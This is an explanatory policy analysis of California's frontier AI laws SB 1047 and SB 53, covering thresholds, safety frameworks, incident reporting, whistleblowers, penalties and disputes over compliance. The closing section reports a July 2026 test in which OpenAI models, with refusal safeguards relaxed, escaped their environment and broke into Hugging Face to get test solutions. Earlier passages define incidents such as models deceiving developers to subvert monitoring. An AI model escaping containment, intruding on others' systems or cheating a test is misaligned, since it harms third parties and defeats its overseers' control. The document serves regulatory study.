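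## California's SB 1047: duties before training and release

A law can impose safety duties on a developer before release without requiring official approval of its model. California's legislature passed a bill of this kind, SB 1047, in August 2024. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had introduced it that February. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, so it never took effect.

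### Which models and which harms

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", defined as those trained using more than 10^26 operations and at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. When the bill was halfway through the legislature, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the day had been trained using about a tenth as many operations.

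From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the computation threshold every year. It could not have changed the cost threshold, which would have moved only with inflation. A run that just met both thresholds would use 10^26 operations and cost $100 million. If the price of computation halved, the same run would cost $50 million and fall outside the law, however dangerous the resulting model. The committee anticipated this and wrote that the legislature might have to lower the cost threshold itself.

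The bill also covered some fine-tuned models, which are models trained further on additional data after they are finished. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. But much cheaper fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. The committee cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and OpenAI guidance implying that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million, starts to change a model's behaviour. The bill therefore required the original developer to test for what others might later do to its model, and the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee the result.

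The duties were all meant to prevent "critical harm". The bill listed three kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it.

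A final clause added other grave harms of comparable severity. The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, and harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. The bill did not define "mass casualties".

### Before training

Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and tampering, including by skilled and well-funded attackers, and be able to shut down the training run, the model and every copy under its control. Open-source developers had feared that an earlier draft would require them to build a switch into models that other people had already downloaded. The committee's amendments in June limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls.

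The developer also had to write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. It had to describe how the developer would test the model, when the developer would shut it down, and how the developer would deal with later modifications. The protocol's requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had met them. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, publish a redacted version of the protocol, and show the attorney general the full text on request.

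Developers could choose what went into the protocol, provided that following it would satisfy their duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer whose protocol fell short of this standard would have broken the law even if it followed the protocol fully.

The bill also covered companies that operate large computing clusters. If a customer bought enough computation to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer, determine whether it intended to train one, keep records for seven years, and be able to cut the customer off. These records would have helped the state find a developer that had not come forward.

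### Before use or release

A developer had further duties before making a covered model available to anyone else, or using it internally for anything beyond training, evaluating the model or complying with the law. SB 1047 therefore covered such internal use, which a licence to release does not.

The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep a record of the tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model. Being able to trace harm in this way would have made it easier for victims to sue.

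SB 1047 would also have prohibited a developer from using or releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It set no threshold for how large a risk had to be to count as unreasonable. When the evidence is inconclusive, a developer that needs a licence has to wait, but under SB 1047 it could have made its own judgement and released the model. The attorney general would then have had to persuade a court that the judgement was wrong.

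### After release

Within 30 days of first using or releasing a model, the developer had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, and then another every year. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance with the duties described so far, and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It did not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

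Developers had 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general, starting when they learned of it or had good reason to believe it had happened. The bill defined this as "an incident that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring" in any of four ways:

1. A model acts on its own, other than at a user's request.
2. Somebody steals, misuses or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, or the weights escape or get out by accident.
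3. Technical or administrative controls fail critically.
4. Somebody uses the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

SB 1047's duty to report safety incidents applied even if nobody was hurt, so it covered near misses, most of which fall outside the later SB 53. The requirement that an incident "demonstrably" increase the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage would have caused arguments. A model that breaks out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, has plainly acted on its own, but its developer could still dispute that the episode raised that risk.

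The bill also protected employees, including contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers, who took concerns to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner. The protection applied to warnings about any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including models below the thresholds, even if the employer had broken no law. Developers had to provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns, give monthly updates to anyone who used it, and pass the disclosures to directors every quarter. If a company kept a model internal, these employees might have been the state's only source of information about it.

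### Courts in place of a licensing authority

SB 1047 did not require officials to approve models. The committee's analysis of an earlier draft said that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime", though that draft came closer to one than the final bill did. From 2028, the draft would have required developers to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The final bill has no such requirement. It created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations and guidance, but the board had no authority over individual models.

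The attorney general could enforce the law by suing developers who broke it. Civil penalties were available only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a $100 million training run, those limits are $10 million and $30 million, which would do little to deter a company from skipping a precaution that costs $200 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, which could have been far larger.

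The amended bill would have let the state act before anyone was harmed, though press reports disagreed about this. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that the bill no longer allowed the attorney general to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reported that the attorney general could seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, against a company that released an unsafe model. The bill's text supports Platformer's account, because it required harm or an imminent threat for the civil penalties but not for injunctions. The attorney general could have gone to court at once if a developer had published no protocol or was about to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

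But the attorney general would often have learned of the danger too late. The bill required developers to publish their protocols before training, so the state would have known what tests they planned, but it did not require them to submit the results until the first compliance statement, due up to 30 days after release. By then a court could not have recalled any weights the developer had published. Requiring the statement 30 days before release would have given the attorney general time to seek an injunction, and developers still would not have needed anyone's permission to release a model.

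Two provisions dealt with companies that try to escape liability. A developer could not use its contracts to shift liability onto its customers. If affiliated companies had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid paying, a court could hold all of them responsible for the full amount. The second provision addressed the judgment-proof problem when companies created it on purpose, but not when the whole group was worth less than the harm. The bill did not require developers to carry insurance.

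### The amendments of August 2024

Many of these features date from 15 August 2024, when Wiener accepted amendments in the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. Anthropic had asked for several of them. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood and objected above all to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to penalise a developer for inadequate precautions when nothing had gone wrong.

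Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state was likely to require the wrong ones. This reasoning resembled Shavell's argument about who knows most. Anthropic's own safety framework had taken months to draft, and the first product launch under it had still revealed many ambiguities. The company proposed requiring developers to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but letting them decide its contents. If a defect in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

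This scheme would let sceptics of catastrophic risk choose not to guard against dangers they did not believe in. Anthropic counted this as an advantage and wrote that they would do so at their own peril, but it is a weakness because the harm would fall mostly on other people. Shavell's model favours a mandatory standard for companies that underestimate a danger.

| What Anthropic asked for | What the final bill did |
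|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or false protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Limited civil penalties to harm or imminent threats, but allowed injunctions for any violation |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Did so |
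| Remove references to perjury | Removed them |
| Drop rules on uniform pricing | Dropped them |
| Drop customer checks by computing companies | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept the limit of 72 hours |
| Exclude contractors from whistleblower protection | Kept them in |

The Frontier Model Division would have been a new state office that accredited auditors, reviewed developers' certifications, set the computation thresholds and advised the attorney general on violations. Without it, California would have had no specialist regulator of frontier AI, and the attorney general's lawyers would have had less help judging technical evidence. Wiener told KQED that he had made the amendments largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and the governor during a severe budget deficit. He had also listened to safety groups, academics and start-ups, and said he would not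 have agreed to amendments that made the bill weak.

The amendments also changed the legal standard. The June draft required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk, which a developer cannot give if its tests are inconclusive. The final bill required "reasonable care". This standard concerns the developer's conduct, and a developer can take all the care that current science allows without knowing whether its model is safe. Because the field's tests are so poor, this was probably the most important amendment.

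To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how it compared with developers of similarly powerful models. These factors were not conclusive, so a well-written protocol alone would not have protected a developer from liability. They would have reduced the uncertainty about legal standards that Kolstad and colleagues identified as a reason companies take too little care. The comparison with other developers is flawed when there are only a handful of them, because a careless developer would look normal if the others were careless too.

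### Supporters and opponents

The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Its supporters also included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). They argued that the bill mostly turned existing promises into law. Sixteen companies had committed in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but nothing stopped them from abandoning or misdescribing those frameworks.

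In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) became cautiously more favourable to the bill, judging that the benefits of the amended version "likely outweigh its costs" and that the burden on companies like itself was feasible. It still worried about the breadth of the attorney general's power to seek injunctions and about the agency's binding rules for auditors. It also suggested that detailed rules might become appropriate once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two or three years (2026 or 2027).

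Opponents of the bill included Meta, the California Chamber of Commerce and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in technology. Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress asked Newsom to veto it. After the amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged improvements but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill (KQED, *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*). Russell Wald of Stanford University said the amendments were more about optics than substance, and that they appeased a couple of leading companies while ignoring academics and open-source developers.

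Some of the criticism was mistaken. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* urged the governor to judge the bill by its text rather than by popular accounts of it. A start-up that built a product on another developer's model would have had no duties unless it spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, and academics could hardly have reached the thresholds.

The objection about open-source models was better founded. The Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the person who misuses a model, because the developer cannot foresee or block every use. A company that publishes a model's weights can neither monitor users nor restore safeguards they remove. Such a company would have had more trouble showing that the remaining risk was reasonable, so the bill would have discouraged some open releases. Whether that is a fault depends on how dangerous the models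 are.

Share prices offer some evidence of the bill's likely cost to the industry. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill in his newsletter, thezvi, checked them on 17 September, when the odds of Newsom signing fell from 46% to 20% on a prediction market, and on the first trading day after the veto. He found no substantial movement on either day, even in Nvidia, which sells chips to the whole industry. Investors evidently did not expect the bill to do serious damage to the largest companies. Share prices are much weaker evidence of its likely effect on start-ups and open-source projects, whose complaints were the loudest.

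Mowshowitz reports a poll in which 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, although few voters had thought much about the subject. The AI Policy Institute had agreed on the poll's wording with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the bill.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that the state might have to act without Congress. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computation, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He argued that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, while smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the public might feel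 safer than it was.

Newsom was right that the bill's scope was too narrow. A model that cost $90 million to train was exempt from the main duties whatever it could do, and the Government Operations Agency had no power to change that. Developers can also give a small model some of a large model's abilities, at a fraction of the cost, by training it on the large model's outputs. These are good reasons to lower or replace the cost threshold, but not to prefer no law, which leaves the large models unregulated too. Mowshowitz doubted that Newsom's objection was sincere, because Newsom had warned only weeks earlier that the bill might have a chilling effect, and a broader bill would have had a larger one.

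The complaint about basic functions fits the text less well. A model's size determined whether its developer had to investigate it, but release depended on the risk of critical harm. The bill would not have restricted the use of a large model that posed no such risk. Its developer would still have had to write a protocol and pay for audits, which is a real burden if the model turns out to be harmless. A shop that used the same model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under the bill.

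Mowshowitz's main reply was that regulating by use cannot prevent catastrophes, because a general-purpose model can serve any purpose once people have it, and someone planning an attack will not obey a rule about permitted uses. He is right about the harms that SB 1047 listed. Someone designing a pathogen in secret is hard to find, and the developer may be the last party able to stop them. Newsom's approach of regulating by use can work for a hospital that uses AI to read scans, which is easy to find and already answers to regulators. It suits harms such as unfair decisions about loans or medical care, which SB 1047 did not address.

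Wiener replied that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public", and that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. He did not address the question of size and use, and his reply bears more directly on Newsom's demand that regulation rest on empirical evidence. Test records, audits and incident reports would have supplied such evidence, but without a law the state had to rely on whatever companies chose to disclose.

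Newsom's later decisions suggest that he could accept regulating models by size. After the veto he convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In September 2025 he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which also selects models by training computation.

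## California's SB 53: published safety frameworks and incident reports

The working group that Newsom convened after the veto published its final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. According to National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025), the group recommended what it called a "trust but verify" approach, with more transparency, reporting of adverse events, and thresholds that lawmakers can adapt as the technology changes.

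Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how California should carry out the approach. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a legislature that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. They propose making developers produce the missing evidence first. The state trusts developers to design their own precautions because they have most of the technical expertise, but it requires them to disclose the supporting evidence and has public bodies check their claims. Legislators can then draw on the results when writing later laws.

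Shavell's theory supports part of this argument, since disclosure is an inexpensive way for a regulator to learn which models need a precaution. Like reports of near misses, disclosures help only if somebody can act on them before a catastrophe.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

### Two classes of developer

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Computation used for later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Unlike SB 1047, the law has no cost threshold. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

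SB 53 requires all frontier developers to publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and report to the state on internal use of their models. The civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so the law sets no fine for a smaller company that conceals an incident.

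The revenue threshold spares start-ups the paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to danger because a well-funded laboratory can train a very capable model before it has sold anything. Schmitz found that a mandatory standard is most useful for companies that could not pay damages, and SB 53 exempts many such companies. The legislature acknowledged in the law's preamble that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

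By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions. Only the legislature can change them. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general do so, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### What counts as catastrophic

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

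- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The financial threshold is twice the one in SB 1047, and a specific number of casualties replaces that bill's undefined "mass casualties". As in SB 1047, information that people can readily get elsewhere does not count. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

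The clause on cyberattacks is narrower than its counterpart in SB 1047, which also covered models that gave precise instructions for an attack. If a criminal gang closely directs a model to break into a power grid, the attack may fall outside SB 53's definition because humans oversee the model throughout. Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) also wanted the law to cover disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage. Those harms build up over many events, so a law about single disasters is poorly suited to reducing them.

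### The framework and the release report

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. It has to explain how it:

1. incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
2. sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applies safeguards once it has assessed a model against those thresholds;
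4. reviews the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updates the framework;
7. protects unreleased model weights;
8. identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. makes sure that its own staff carry out these processes;
10. manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

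The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The text does not explicitly bind the developer to the old version until then. A developer could therefore argue that it may relax a commitment, release a model under the relaxed terms and publish the change a few weeks later.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It may redact trade secrets and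 details that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. A developer must withhold a model because of its assessment results only if its own framework says so.

Developers do not have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate these risks if nobody outside can check them. It argues that developers have little incentive to do so, because the reports create a written record that regulators can use if a claim later proves misleading. That record deters developers only if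 someone can discover the truth, and outside researchers cannot compare the summaries with the company's public statements because the summaries are confidential.

### Four kinds of incident

Frontier developers of both sizes must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
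2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Under this definition, only deception can be reportable before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to tell California until somebody was hurt. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours. California officials have said that the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 did not meet the threshold either.

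The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Unlike SB 1047, the law has no clause on incidents that a developer had good reason to suspect, so a company that discovers incidents late because it monitors its models badly also gets a later deadline.

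Members of the public can also report incidents, through a confidential portal on the website of the state's emergency office, Cal OES. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 1 January 2027 it must produce an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information for the legislature and the governor. The office may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is roughly as strict or stricter.

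Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report frankly, but it limits what others can learn. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that systematic monitoring has made aviation, nuclear power and medicine safer. It criticises SB 53's reporting duty for covering only a handful of developers and requiring no public disclosure. Annual totals will rarely give other developers enough detail to fix the same fault, and SB 53 does not require California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, to warn them.

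### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority to address the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel like the one in SB 1047. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

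SB 53's whistleblower protections are strong, but they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrow scope to late amendments. SB 1047 would have protected a much wider group. California's general whistleblower law still covers an engineer outside the safety team who reports a violation of SB 53, but it may not protect one who reports a danger that the company never promised to prevent.

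A large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or submit a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or if it makes a prohibited false statement. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum is about 0.2% of that revenue. A developer that weighed only the fines would need to expect 200 violations at the maximum penalty to justify the $200 million precaution in the earlier example. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so a court might treat a broken promise as one violation or as one for every model it affected.

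### What the legislature dropped

SB 53 omits the parts of SB 1047 that could have stopped a release or let an outsider judge it.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No bar on release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down all copies it controls | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | No audit; framework must describe the use of third parties |
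| Standard of safety | Reasonable care | The developer's own framework |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Injunctions against unsafe release | Available to the attorney general | No provision |

Senator Scott Wiener's office emphasised that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. The law states that its duties do not limit people's existing rights or remedies, so a victim can still sue for negligence, and complying with SB 53 is not a complete defence.

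### A broken promise as the offence

Under SB 53, a court decides whether a developer followed its published safety framework and told the truth about doing so, whereas SB 1047 would have had the court decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models without testing whether they could help a novice make a biological weapon. One company's framework promises an outside test before every release, and the other's says the company will consider outside testing where appropriate. The first company has broken the law because it didn't follow its own framework. The second took no more care but probably complied, since it described its approach to third-party assessment as the law requires. A legal department that wants to avoid penalties will therefore prefer vague commitments to firm ones.

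The rule on false statements is stricter in some ways. It covers anything a developer says about catastrophic risk, including in interviews and marketing, and it also forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. But it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Breaches of the framework itself have no such exemption, so a developer that breaks a clear promise by honest mistake can still face a penalty.

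SB 53 resembles the scheme that Anthropic proposed in July 2024, but it doesn't make a company share liability for a catastrophe if its defective plan contributed to it. Ordinary negligence law may have a similar effect, since a victim could cite a weak framework as evidence of carelessness. But lawyers could also use an ambitious framework to show that a company knew about precautions it had failed to take, which would give companies another reason to promise little.

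Defenders of the law argue that nobody could yet write a better standard. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability and to gather the information future policy will need. The design has also proved politically durable. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to state AI regulation. New York and Illinois have enacted broadly similar laws.

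The main objection to SB 53 is that California has few means of verifying what developers say. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom saying that the law "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that preventing catastrophes requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, but SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions".

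The objection is right about the law's text. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a laboratory, test a model or demand the evidence behind a summary. The Carnegie report defends the approach as a critical first step but accepts that it is incomplete. It says California must strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also lists basic questions the state still has to settle, such as how detailed a framework should be. The contributors' inside knowledge of the subject is a strength, but also a reason for some caution, because since working on the report one has moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the Office of Emergency Services.

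OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### How much the frameworks promise

The frameworks now set the legal standard, so their contents matter as much as the statute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks just before SB 53 took effect. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave each company a score with supporting quotations on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

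These scores measure what the companies wrote, not how safely they behaved. Some scores are low because nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI the way engineers estimate the risks of a reactor. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not making commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

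The frameworks are weakest in the areas that matter most in court. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most reserved discretion over important decisions, such as whether to pause development, with phrases like "may consider". Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a means of holding companies to account, and note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53.

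Companies published fuller frameworks in the law's first months. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reviewed evidence up to 3 June and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all expanded their frameworks, but that these still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear rules about who decides. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger levels. SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes them with a justification.

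### Changes that readers do not hear about

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often companies explain such changes. Zhu collected every public version Zhu could find of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven companies. For 64% of the material changes, someone who read only the company's account of the revision would not learn both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. In about half of those cases, the account mentioned the general type of commitment, and in the rest it did not mention even that.

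Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The companies also added 173 new commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the share to just under half. Companies did not identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

One of Zhu's examples is Google DeepMind's threshold for when a model is speeding up AI research dangerously. The earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The later version compared progress only with "historical rates", and the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. An outsider could have tried to measure a doubling but would struggle to prove that a model had passed the vaguer threshold.

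SB 53's duty to justify changes has not visibly improved their disclosure. The share of unidentified changes was 60% in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards, though Zhu cautions that so few revisions cannot establish cause. Zhu found no account of any kind for xAI's revision of June 2026, which made 44 material changes. It is hard to see how so many changes could need no justification, though Zhu does not call this a breach and the statute does not define a "material modification".

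The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because language models did the first coding and the reliability checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models often gave different answers about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. The finding that companies loosened more existing commitments than they tightened held up better under the checks. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction, which they could do by publishing a marked-up copy. Anthropic already does this for most revisions of its main policy, but did not for the largest one.

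### Alleged breaches

The first public accusation that a company had violated the law came within six weeks of it taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI's chief executive said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. At that level, the framework required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

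OpenAI denied any breach. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had not found this ability in its tests of GPT-5.3-Codex. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 1047, replied that the wording did not seem ambiguous to him.

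The dispute is about how to read a document that OpenAI wrote. The company kept its promise if the clarification only explained what the framework had always meant, but if the clarification changed the meaning, OpenAI may have released the model in breach of the original terms. California has no regulator that set the requirement itself and could say what it meant, so a court would have to decide. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

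The Midas Project made a second accusation in September, claiming that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including assessments of loss of control, and had not done so for its new Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone can look for a missing document, so outsiders can judge this kind of complaint much more easily than they can check whether a company's safeguards work as described. At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

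California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Deceptive claims about catastrophic risk can also violate SB 53, but that law lets the attorney general seek only a fine. In this suit, Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct.

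## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the limits of the reporting duty

SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. California officials decided that the intrusion fell below the law's reporting threshold.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In a statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the test used a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. It had relaxed the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such tasks, and it ran the test in an environment without direct internet access. The models escaped this environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

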